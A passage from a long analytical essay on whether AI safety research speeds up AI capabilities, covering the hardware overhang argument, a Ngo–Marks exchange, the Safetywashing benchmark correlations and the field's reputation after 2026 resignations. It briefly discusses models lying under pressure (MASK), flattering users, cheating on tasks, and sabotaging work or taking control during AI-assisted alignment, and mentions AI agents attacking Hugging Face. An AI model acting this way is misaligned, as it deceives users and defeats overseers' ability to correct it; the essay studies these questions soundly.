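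The motives in this history are harder to check than the papers, models and dates, and Ngo has already had to withdraw a claim about Amodei's. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. Commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from "a well-placed source" that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo conceded that he had no inside information and had inferred the claim from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author.

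Ngo says he is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, but not that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. Judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences, which he doesn't trust himself to do.

### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers thought speeding up AI was itself good for safety, because it would prevent a hardware overhang and the sudden jump in capabilities that could follow. Christiano applied the same reasoning to money and public awareness. He compared underinvestment in language-model agents to "dry tinder", since companies would later rush to collect the easy gains. He argued that avoiding RLHF would let people underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. He also thought a world where the decisive training runs cost $10 billion would be significantly better than one where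 they cost $1 billion, because there would be less room for spending to increase suddenly.

The argument works if the supply of chips doesn't depend on AI's success. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year. If companies train a new model each year, each one uses twice the computing power of the last. If they stop training for four years and then use every chip, the next model uses 16 times as much as the last. But companies buy chips because AI makes money, so a pause could slow the growth of the stock. If it grew by only 40% a year during the pause, it would be a little under four times as large at the end. The jump would be much smaller, and the world would have gained four years.

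Ngo objects that people chose whichever ingredient of AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would hold progress back later. Some argued for faster algorithms, others for more investment, better public understanding or easier visas for AI researchers. Each argument depends on some other ingredient staying scarce, but together they leave hardly any that would. The ordinary assumption is that things take time, so doing more now lets people do more later.

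Hardware was the best remaining candidate for a limit. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests chip supply responds strongly to AI's success. He also remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would ease a hardware overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but more factories would add to the hardware he had said worried him.

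Many safety researchers now also take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more chips. Ngo argues that if this is possible, work justified by the hardware overhang has moved the world directly towards it. A defender of that work could answer that it is better to reach that point while chips are scarce. That only helps if the early progress did not itself greatly increase the number of chips, and the investment figures suggest that it did.

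Some of Ngo's opponents have partly conceded this point. One commenter, who encourages people to work at frontier companies, used to find the argument extremely convincing but now counts recent events as reasonable evidence against it. He thinks that if the boom in language models had come four years later, the extra hardware would not have made it much faster.

### A reply from inside Anthropic

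Samuel Marks of Anthropic also called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". In his reply to Ngo, he says he leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. *Sam Marks*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, calls the team Cognitive Oversight and says it works on honesty, auditing models for misalignment and improving oversight.

Marks agrees with Ngo that the boundary is blurred, but he thinks it always was. Anyone who studies alignment will run into questions about capabilities, and avoiding those questions or keeping the answers secret is poor science. He also defends doing RLHF before debate. If researchers had started with debate and it had worked, they could not have told whether the debating helped or human judgements alone would have been enough.

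Marks thinks progress on alignment will almost inevitably speed up commercialisation, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A critic who shows that safety research accelerated AI therefore also has to count what it achieved. Marks thinks present AI systems could do a great deal of harm but mostly don't, that they reason in text people can read, and that they can help with tasks nobody can score automatically. He says he would change his career if a careful comparison showed that work like his had made things worse.

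Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes this mostly to luck. He declines to make the comparison because he doesn't think anyone can do it reliably. This leaves his argument incomplete, because he has good evidence that safety researchers helped speed up AI but none that the world would be safer if they had stayed away. Marks has no full accounting either, and this is a bigger problem for him than for Ngo if people who impose a serious risk owe others a justification.

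Marks also compared researchers in his position to engineers who improve a weapon's aim to spare civilians, knowing that the same improvement will make their army fight more effectively. Ngo liked the analogy. Marks acknowledged that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his team's research makes models more commercially valuable and colleagues might object to giving it to competitors.

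### Choosing projects and holding results back

A researcher can still ask whether a project does more for safety than for capabilities. Suppose making powerful AI safe needs ten more years of research, and powerful AI is eight years away, so the research will finish two years late. If a project completes a year's worth of that research but brings AI a year closer, the research will still finish two years late. If it brings AI only a month closer, the research will finish 13 months late.

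Safety research does less good if somebody else would soon have done it anyway. One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that companies already have an incentive to fix problems that customers and executives can see. A safety researcher who fixes them early may not speed up safety progress, while the company gets to its next model sooner. The commenter concluded that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless unless someone has a specific argument for it. Another commenter added that companies can't deploy a model they can't align, so unsolved alignment problems also slow them down.

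This reasoning favours problems that companies would otherwise neglect, but those are harder to study, and some of the work on them will produce nothing useful. It also leaves out the harm a badly behaved model does before the company fixes it.

Researchers can also keep quiet about discoveries that would mainly help capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped publishing its research by default for this reason. Janus, an independent researcher, knew more than a year before most people that models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step. Ngo understands that she did not publicise this widely because she feared speeding up AI progress. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed similar ideas in early 2023, saw that they would make language models more capable, and went back to theory.

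Silence has drawbacks, and its benefits are uncertain. Kulveit says that nobody gives a group credit for steps it didn't take, and that his own group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Someone who had urged the research group EleutherAI not to publicise step-by-step reasoning is no longer sure the request made a difference and might not make it again. Other people found the technique anyway, and it is now standard.

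In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies build products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. Companies under competitive pressure can also reassign staff to work they didn't agree to do, and they benefit from looking serious about safety. The concerns about products and new ideas also apply outside the companies, as the example of METR and AutoGPT suggests.

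Ellen reaches a firm verdict because he also thinks safety methods cannot catch up with the models' growing complexity. If he is right, safety research has almost no benefit, and even a small acceleration of capabilities makes it harmful. Someone who gives technical safety research a reasonable chance of success can accept every side effect he describes and still support some of it.

### What safety benchmarks measure

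Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle part of this question in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. They measured whether models that are more capable in general also score better on the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers use to measure safety. If so, a company could improve its safety scores simply by training a bigger model.

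They first gave each model a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. Across 26 chat models, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. The large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a small Qwen model scored −7.56.

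They then ranked the models by this capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capabilities tests was 0.68. The table gives some results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

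| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
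| Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | Human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capabilities. The result for a given property depended heavily on how researchers measured it. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure without this reward had a correlation of only 0.20.

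Ren and colleagues conclude that arguments are a poor way to decide which research counts as safety, and that every new safety benchmark should be published with its correlation with general capabilities. They also note that people often accept research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, which supports Ngo's complaint about the label.

However, the study tested benchmarks, not the side effects of research. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to get better safety scores, but it does not follow that improving the score makes a model more capable. A safety method could improve one model's score without changing its abilities. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

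The negative correlations are the best evidence that safety and capabilities are different things. The more capable models tended to flatter users more and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A company that only made its models more capable would have made both problems worse, so somebody had to work on them separately from capabilities.

MASK, a benchmark that several of the same researchers published in 2025, supports the same conclusion. It checks whether a model contradicts what it believes when someone pressures it to lie. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Earlier tests had confused accuracy with honesty, which MASK was able to measure separately.

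### When AI does the safety research

Companies now want AI systems to do some alignment research. Anthropic describes a study in which participants in its Fellows programme examined whether language models could help to align themselves. The models, acting as researchers, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model helps to train a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more intelligent than they are.

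Alignment researchers and capabilities researchers both have to form hypotheses, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Ngo therefore expects that making models better at alignment research will also make them better at capabilities research, and speed up AI's self-improvement. He suspects that if companies had tried this a few years ago, they could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team thinks the case for training models to help with conceptual safety research is very tenuous, and wishes people would stop.

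Marks defends a version of the plan in which each generation of AI would help people make the next one safe, provided it did not try to take control or sabotage the work. Small improvements in honesty or usefulness would then matter a lot. Ngo replies that a company gets no clear signal of how close its models are to a takeover, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed.

Methods for overseeing AI are also hard to keep apart from capabilities research. Engineers can easily train a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but not on tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as writing a sound investigation report. Better oversight would let them train models on such tasks and help them catch models that cheat. Ngo predicts that oversight will soon be good enough to produce valuable training data, but not good enough to control much more capable systems.

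Once an AI system can do both safety and capabilities research, its skills no longer show which kind of research a project is. The way a company uses the system still can, because someone has to decide how much computing power goes to finding flaws in current models and how much to building the next one. Marks favours requiring companies to devote a substantial amount of their computing power to research that they publish. Outsiders could check compliance with such a rule far more easily than a researcher's motives.

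### A matter of degree

Ngo no longer uses "alignment research" as a rallying cry and prefers to support people of integrity who are trying to understand AI scientifically. That may be a good way to choose colleagues, but they would still need to compare their work's effects on safety and capabilities, because good science can also make AI more capable. Ngo accepts this when he praises some research on how neural networks learn but calls it "much more capabilities-relevant" than other work he likes.

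Many cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred. An engineer who makes pretraining cheaper mainly increases capabilities. Someone who removes knowledge of biological weapons from a finished model mainly makes it safer, and gives the company little that helps it train the next one. Production RLHF, automated alignment research and much of scalable oversight lie in between. How much they add to safety relative to capabilities depends on what the company would have done anyway and how it uses the result.

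The history of RLHF gives a reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much their work helps safety compared with capabilities. Many of them wanted both safer AI and an important role in building it, and they usually accepted arguments that let them have both. So the more a project helps the company's products, the stronger the evidence for its safety benefits should be, and the team's name should count for very little.

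Irving helped bring language models to DeepMind and has since joined the UK government's AI Security Institute. When he explained the move, he wrote that technical safety work at the companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He still thought the arguments for doing this work were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

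## Does capabilities work damage the field's reputation?

A researcher can have a good reason for building AI and still look like a hypocrite to people outside the company. Critics of capabilities work say this has cost the field a great deal of trust. They make four separate claims:

- The public dismisses warnings about AI as marketing or hypocrisy, because the people who give them are also building it.
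- Independent research groups lose trust when their staff leave to build AI.
- The label "AI safety" has come to cover ordinary product work, so it tells outsiders very little.
- People blame AI research as a whole for what companies do with it.

Each of these claims requires evidence both that distrust exists and that it comes from capabilities work, rather than from something else about AI or about the people who warn of it.

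### A confession or an advertisement

The reaction to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a rough test of the first claim. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. If people dismiss such warnings from those who build AI, we would expect sceptics to have been the first to dismiss these.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one sceptic who took the warning seriously. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He describes such an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He considers most of these agents harmless, including the coding assistants that millions of people use, but he worries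 about a narrow group that companies equip with hacking tools, exempt from most safety checks and leave running unsupervised for days.

Newport thinks the risk of extinction is not real, but he was still furious with Anthropic. He wrote that its employees claimed to be building what they themselves believed to be a weapon of mass destruction. His complaint is close to the argument from acknowledged risk, because he condemned them for acting against their own belief.

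He also wrote that the employees had declared they had no interest in stopping, but the posts he quotes include no such declaration. No one at Anthropic threatened to kill people, though his title suggests someone did. He thinks the companies could give up the dangerous agents with almost no loss of revenue, but he offers no figures. Agents that can work alone for a long time are among the products the companies most want to sell.

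The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reacted similarly in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), writing that the companies were by their own admission doing something irreversible and very dangerous without the public's consent. He doesn't worry much about extinction, because people live all over the world and would fight back, but he does worry about AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on infrastructure. He thinks the models are dangerous because they are unreliable, not because they are too intelligent.

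Marcus acknowledged that some of the talk "may just be marketing", but he cited Hubinger's post as a reason to act. He wanted people to boycott generative AI until the companies could make it trustworthy. Newport called the boycott a good start and suggested that Congress might act next.

Both men believed Hubinger when he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. His warning greatly strengthened their case against the companies, but neither came to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

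The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more dismissive. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, before he trained a model. He cited Coxon's fellowship at a London college for political technology and his scholarship from a foundation that funds much of the movement. Goertzel's source for the scholarship was another group's reading of the foundation's records, and he called the exact sum "online gossip". He concluded that Coxon's resignation was part of an organised media strategy, though he accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

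If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's own work was not what first frightened him. His fear could still be sincere and his warning true, and most people who resign in protest want others to notice. Goertzel also objects to Coxon's activism, not his work as a builder. He could have made the same complaint more easily about someone who had spent those three years at a campaign group.

The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is more plausible when chief executives give them. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, an online post apparently by Less_raichu, claims that ordinary people "smell a rat" when the two men talk about safety. According to the post, people mostly hear about existential risk from executives who conspicuously don't ask for a shutdown, so they distrust anyone else who raises it. The post originally said that safety advocates themselves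 tend to call for supercharging OpenAI and Anthropic, but its author softened this after a commenter replied that they had never met such people.

The post offers impressions and no data. Some readers who commented on Newport's essay do fit the post's description. One thought developers were letting people's fears grow so they could pose as the makers of a revolutionary technology, and another thought the large companies wanted regulation that would keep out smaller rivals. Several others were simply frightened or angry. The comments show that the suspicion exists, but not how many people share it.

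Polls show widespread distrust of how companies handle AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% said not too much or none. Among about 1,000 AI experts, the figure was 55%. Polling by Gallup and Bentley University suggests that trust rose from a low level, with the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly increasing from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

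These polls came before the events of 2026, and their questions were about the companies' conduct. A person who distrusts OpenAI might dismiss its warnings as advertising, or might be more willing to believe that its products are dangerous. These reactions have opposite effects on the safety field, and we can't tell which one people have from their answers to a question about responsible behaviour.

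### Why builders may be more convincing

A builder's warning may also carry more weight than an outsider's. A tobacco executive who says that cigarettes kill is more convincing than a campaigner who says so, because the admission goes against the executive's own interests. Builders have also worked with the systems they describe. Coxon's post did not surprise Newport much, because he remembered a former OpenAI engineer making similar claims in 2023. But he was shocked that people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with it.

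Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the reach of several warnings from people who had left AI companies:

| Who | Left | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 100 million within days |

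Coxon, Leike and Sharma had all worked at a frontier company, so that alone cannot explain why Coxon got at least 16 times as many views as Leike. Coxon had worked on capabilities, while Leike and Sharma had worked on safety, which fits the idea that people listen more closely to those who build the technology. But these are only three cases, and Coxon's post may also have spread because colleagues immediately backed him up and because it followed a summer in which AI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

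Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered most, because public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible as people keep hearing it. This can happen to both true and false claims. The number of views therefore indicates how widely Coxon's warning spread, but not how many people believed it.

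Politicians' responses are somewhat better evidence that people took Coxon's resignation seriously. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing uncontrollable models. Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report presented the resignation as echoing concerns that people inside and outside the industry had already raised. Coxon's three years of capabilities work do not seem to have discredited him with this audience.

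However, the people in these examples had either left their employer or were willing to embarrass it. Many others keep quiet. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company checked researchers' public statements for risks to its reputation and aimed for either positive attention or none. That person still felt too cautious to say much more. Working at an AI company may therefore discourage people from giving warnings, even if it would make those warnings more credible.

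Researchers could separate these effects by showing the same warning to randomly chosen groups and telling each group that it came from a different person, such as a current capabilities researcher, a former one, a safety researcher at a nonprofit or a university professor. They would need to ask about the danger and about trust in the company separately, because Newport's reaction shows that a warning can greatly lower someone's opinion of a company without changing their estimate of the risk of extinction.

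Public anger at one AI company may help a competitor more than it hurts the company itself. Earlier in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using OpenAI's products, partly because OpenAI's president had donated money to support Donald Trump. According to MediaPost, its organisers claimed that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. The campaign grew during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic's app climbed from 131st place to first in Apple's store. Some customers probably left one frontier company for the other, although Marcus directed his boycott at both.

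### Epoch and Mechanize

Most people cannot check what AI companies say about their own models, so they rely on independent groups to measure those models. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and forecasts where it will lead. It received money from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In April 2025 its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced a new company, Mechanize, with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett.

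Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces where AI models could learn to do people's jobs, along with tests and training data. Its stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company measured its potential market by the world's total wages, around $60 trillion a year. Holly Elmore, leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the launch as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier capabilities work.

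The most serious charge was that the founders had used safety funding against its purpose. One critic first wrote that Epoch's funders wanted to slow AI down, then corrected this to say that they wanted to understand trends in AI so that people could make it safer. On this view, the founders learned about those trends with the funders' money and then used that knowledge to speed AI up.

Barnett denied it, saying that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and redirected it, that Mechanize had separate investors, and that it did not plan to meaningfully use benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary did not mention slowing AI. He also disagreed that an employee must share the views of past funders forever. A critic replied that the word "meaningfully" left him a lot of leeway. Barnett asked for evidence that he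 had done anything improper, and the critic had none.

The founders had also been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and one person who had listened to hours of their interviews was very confident that they did not accept those arguments at all. If so, they may be badly wrong about the danger, but the third premise of the case against capabilities work does not apply to them.

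A better objection is that moving from public-interest work to a lucrative job that conflicts with it can damage trust, even if no promise is broken. One commenter imagined a lawyer who gains skills and a reputation over several years at an environmental group, then moves straight to a well-paid job at a timber company. Governments often restrict what officials can do just after they leave, because even the appearance of private gain from public work reduces trust. The commenter said they would probably find that Barnett had not broken such a rule, but did not want others to conclude that no rule was needed.

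Another critic worried about the effect on hiring. A forecasting group needs people who disagree about AI risk, because a staff of worried people may produce biased forecasts. Colleagues also have to be able to share what they know. If sceptics leave to start AI companies, funders may insist that the group hire only people who share their concerns, which would make it less likely to notice when those concerns were exaggerated. I find this the most convincing account of how Mechanize could have harmed independent research, though nobody has shown that Mechanize led funders to change their hiring rules.

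Epoch's response made some people more suspicious. It reposted the announcement and wished the founders well. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed, but he said that he had grown more sceptical of AI risk since helping to found Epoch and that he supported faster development, partly because older members of his family might otherwise miss the benefits. He also said that his colleagues held varied views and that people who disagreed with him relied heavily on Epoch's work. One of his examples was *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the race to build AI goes badly wrong.

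Epoch had already lost some people's trust because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and reportedly had access to it. But part of the disappointment came from a misunderstanding. One critic had believed that Epoch existed to reduce existential risk, and only later learned that it had explicitly said otherwise. The mistake was easy to make because Epoch had sought donations and staff on the effective altruism movement's main forum.

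Epoch survived the dispute and was still publishing data and benchmarks in 2026. Mechanize started by building training environments for coding agents. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic. If that is right, Mechanize was helping a company whose leaders disagreed with its founders' view that the danger of AI was exaggerated.

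The documented damage to Epoch's reputation was mostly among people who already cared about AI safety. Some of them trusted Epoch less, and several said so publicly. That matters to a nonprofit that depends on their donations, but it doesn't show that governments or journalists stopped believing its figures.

### What the safety label covers

"AI safety" now refers to so many activities that you can't tell much from the name about what someone does. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* says that people worried about human extinction first used the term for their own cause, and that groups with smaller concerns then took it over. Capabilities work did not cause that change. People also began to use the label for product work, as when companies used RLHF to make their chatbots more useful and called this alignment.

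Some people in the safety field expect the label to become even less useful. A commenter on *How the AI Safety Community Can Counter Safety Washing* wanted to work with people who do not expect superintelligence soon, but feared that the alliance would end in "safety washing" or in the kind of rules that companies already apply to online content.

Ngo worries that a vague label also allows circular arguments. In one of his simplified examples, RLHF counts as good alignment research because it prevents a sudden jump in capabilities later. Preventing that jump gives researchers more time for work like RLHF, which is valuable because RLHF is good alignment research. Nobody making this argument has to show that RLHF would make a superintelligent system safe. Few people would argue this plainly, but the gap is easier to miss when every step uses the same word.

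Marks described a further objection when he tried to restate Ngo's position. Even if Marks's research makes AI safer, calling it AI safety work lends credibility to everything else that people call AI safety work. A company could point to excellent research on how models work while asking the public to trust a new model that the research had not made any safer. Better research would make this problem worse because it would lend more credibility.

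This harm is real, but the same argument applies to almost anyone who does good work in a flawed institution. A skilled surgeon improves the reputation of a hospital that is careless about infections. Her patients need her, so we would not usually want her to leave just to avoid helping the hospital's reputation, but we would want her to speak up about the infections, especially if the hospital used her success to distract people from them.

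Safety researchers can similarly limit how much credibility their work gives a company. When Hubinger told the public that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, he made it harder for anyone to cite his team's work as proof that the problem was under control. A researcher who stays silent while the company uses their results to reassure people has a weaker defence. Dropping the label would not help much, because the company could still publicise the results under another name.

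It is also unclear how much credit companies gain from safety research. Anthropic's app became more popular in early 2026, but this followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon, not a research paper. Customers may have rewarded Anthropic for appearing principled, and its reputation for safety may have contributed to that, but we can't tell how much from the rise in downloads.

### Blame for AI research as a whole

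A 2025 study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania gives the fourth claim some support. It found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI research was having unintended consequences. So people seem to hold AI scientists partly responsible for what their work leads to.

But the study does not show that people blame AI scientists for building something the scientists themselves fear. Its respondents could have been thinking of lost jobs, fake videos or cheating in schools. They also judged AI scientists as one group, so we don't know whether OpenAI's behaviour harms the reputation of a researcher who uses AI to study proteins.

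Lichtenberg cites polls on data centres that show strong opposition to the AI industry's growth. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by *The Economist* and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

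These polls show that the AI industry has a political problem, but they are very weak evidence about whether the public trusts AI research, and even weaker evidence about whether capabilities researchers are to blame for any loss of trust. A person can trust AI researchers completely and still object to a higher electricity bill, just as people oppose airports near their homes without thinking badly of aerospace engineers.

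The most forceful critics of September 2026 distinguished between kinds of AI. Marcus defended search engines and route planners, and Newport defended the coding agents that programmers use every day. Readers who know less about AI may not make such distinctions. One of Newport's commenters complained in a single comment that nobody had asked humanity to vote on its extinction, artists on the theft of their work, or the commenter on data centres.

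### Would separating the two communities help?

If closeness to AI companies damages the safety field's credibility, one remedy would be to keep away from them. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander thought AI safety worked roughly as if oil companies and environmentalists all belonged to a single "fossil fuel community". In his analogy, Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety. They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

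He still saw little reason for the field to turn against the companies. A shaming campaign would most harm the companies that respond to shaming, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety might take the lead. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to do so in 2044. He had made up the dates, and he acknowledged that a 30-year delay might change the answer.

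Alexander also thought the field had a lot to lose. The companies paid for safety teams and let them use the latest models. And the field needed to recruit AI researchers, who generally like AI research and might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Some of this looks different now that many employees of frontier companies have signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI down. Researchers like these are unlikely to treat every call for a slower pace as an attack on their profession. Alexander was also mainly concerned with the field's reputation among AI researchers. Friendly relations with the companies could protect that reputation while making the wider public more suspicious.

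The comparison with environmentalists also shows that a safety field with no ties to the AI companies would escape the charge of marketing but still be accused of fanaticism. Nobody suspects Greenpeace of promoting oil companies, but its opponents accuse it of exaggeration and ideology. Goertzel makes much the same accusation against Coxon.

The ties are financial as well as personal. Goertzel points out that Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds much of the effective altruism movement, was an early investor in Anthropic. If safety researchers stopped going to parties with Anthropic's staff but still depended on money from its investors, a suspicious outsider would have little reason to change their mind.

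Some people want much more than separation. In the discussion of an essay in which Soares urged people to speak more bravely about AI risk, one commenter called for moral stigma against everyone who leads, funds or works in the industry, including safety staff. The proposal would later lift the stigma for those who exposed what their employers had done. Part of the commenter's reasoning was that if you say someone is threatening your children and then treat that person as a friend, other people will conclude that you don't believe it.

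This argument has some merit, since we judge people's sincerity partly by their behavior. But people have many reasons to stay on good terms with someone whose work they condemn, including the hope of changing that person's mind. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that the public had noticed which safety researchers had friends at OpenAI, or would trust the researchers more if they ended those friendships.

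Others in the discussion thought critics should condemn the work but be slow to condemn the person. An apology isn't enough to make up for wrongly helping to make someone an outcast. A researcher can still reconsider after hearing that their work might kill everyone, but will probably stop listening if called evil. The advocate of stigma replied that ten years of polite conversation had failed to slow the companies down. Another participant believed most employees of big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but still hesitated to call them evil.

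An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the intended targets of the stigma, doubted that it would work. The discussion had included a comparison to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. The researcher, who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent and became less willing to talk to people who held such views. They also argued that radicals often delay the causes they support. This is one person's reaction, and stigma might work better on students who have not yet chosen a career than on people with colleagues and salaries to defend.

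Some people in the safety field already distance themselves socially from those who work at frontier AI companies. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said that among the people immediately around him, having worked at such a company is a considerable mark against someone, especially if they worked on capabilities. Another person in the same circle avoids close friendships with anyone who works at one. Others disagreed about the wider field, where they said early employees of the companies get more respect and attention than researchers who stayed away.

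Shunning could also reduce the number of credible warnings. An employee thinking of speaking publicly will probably want advice from people outside the company who understand the technology. If those people refuse to meet anyone from a frontier company, the employee may be more likely to keep quiet. Both this and the claim that shunning would restore the field's credibility are guesses about how people would behave.

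The most serious danger is that somebody will treat moral condemnation as permission for violence. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. There is no evidence here that calls for stigma led to the attack. Even so, a movement that describes AI researchers as traitors to their species should expect people to blame it when someone attacks one of them. Alexander ruled out violence in his essay partly because it would immediately destroy public support.

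Rules about money and jobs would address specific causes of distrust without requiring anyone to end a friendship. Research groups could publish who pays for each benchmark and who can see the questions. Funders could state in a grant what staff may do with unpublished results, and ask senior staff to wait before joining or founding an AI company. If Epoch's funders had asked for a one-year wait, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett could have accepted it or turned down the job, and their critics would not have had to argue afterwards about an unwritten promise.

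## Do harms already happening make the distinction matter less?

Most of the case against capabilities work concerns a catastrophe that has not happened. AI systems are also harming people now, and both critics and defenders of the companies sometimes conclude that the distinction between capabilities work and safety research matters less than it seems. Some critics argue that present harms are certain, so we should judge a job by what it does to people today, whatever its label. Others argue that safety researchers share responsibility because their work helps companies sell the harmful products. Defenders argue that the harm is already happening, so a researcher who refuses to contribute protects hardly anyone and should ask instead what would reduce it.

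Only the defenders' argument gives a capabilities researcher a reason to carry on. Both of the critics' arguments extend blame to more people. An engineer who thinks extinction is a fantasy may still know that a product is hurting people, and is still responsible for their part in that harm even if safety teams share the responsibility.

### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote the paper, objected within days in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

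They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But they considered its "powerful digital minds" imaginary, and complained that it addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build products that profit a few firms, that synthetic media was reproducing old forms of oppression, and that power was becoming concentrated in very few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

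Gebru, Bender and colleagues held the builders of AI systems accountable, not the systems themselves. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also denied that the race towards larger models was inevitable, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This view doesn't support an engineer who says that someone else would do the work, because that person would also be making a decision.

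The statement is about companies and regulation, not careers. But if its reasoning is applied to jobs, it also applies to people who fall outside the argument from acknowledged risk. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is practically zero can't use that estimate to dismiss an injury that has already occurred.

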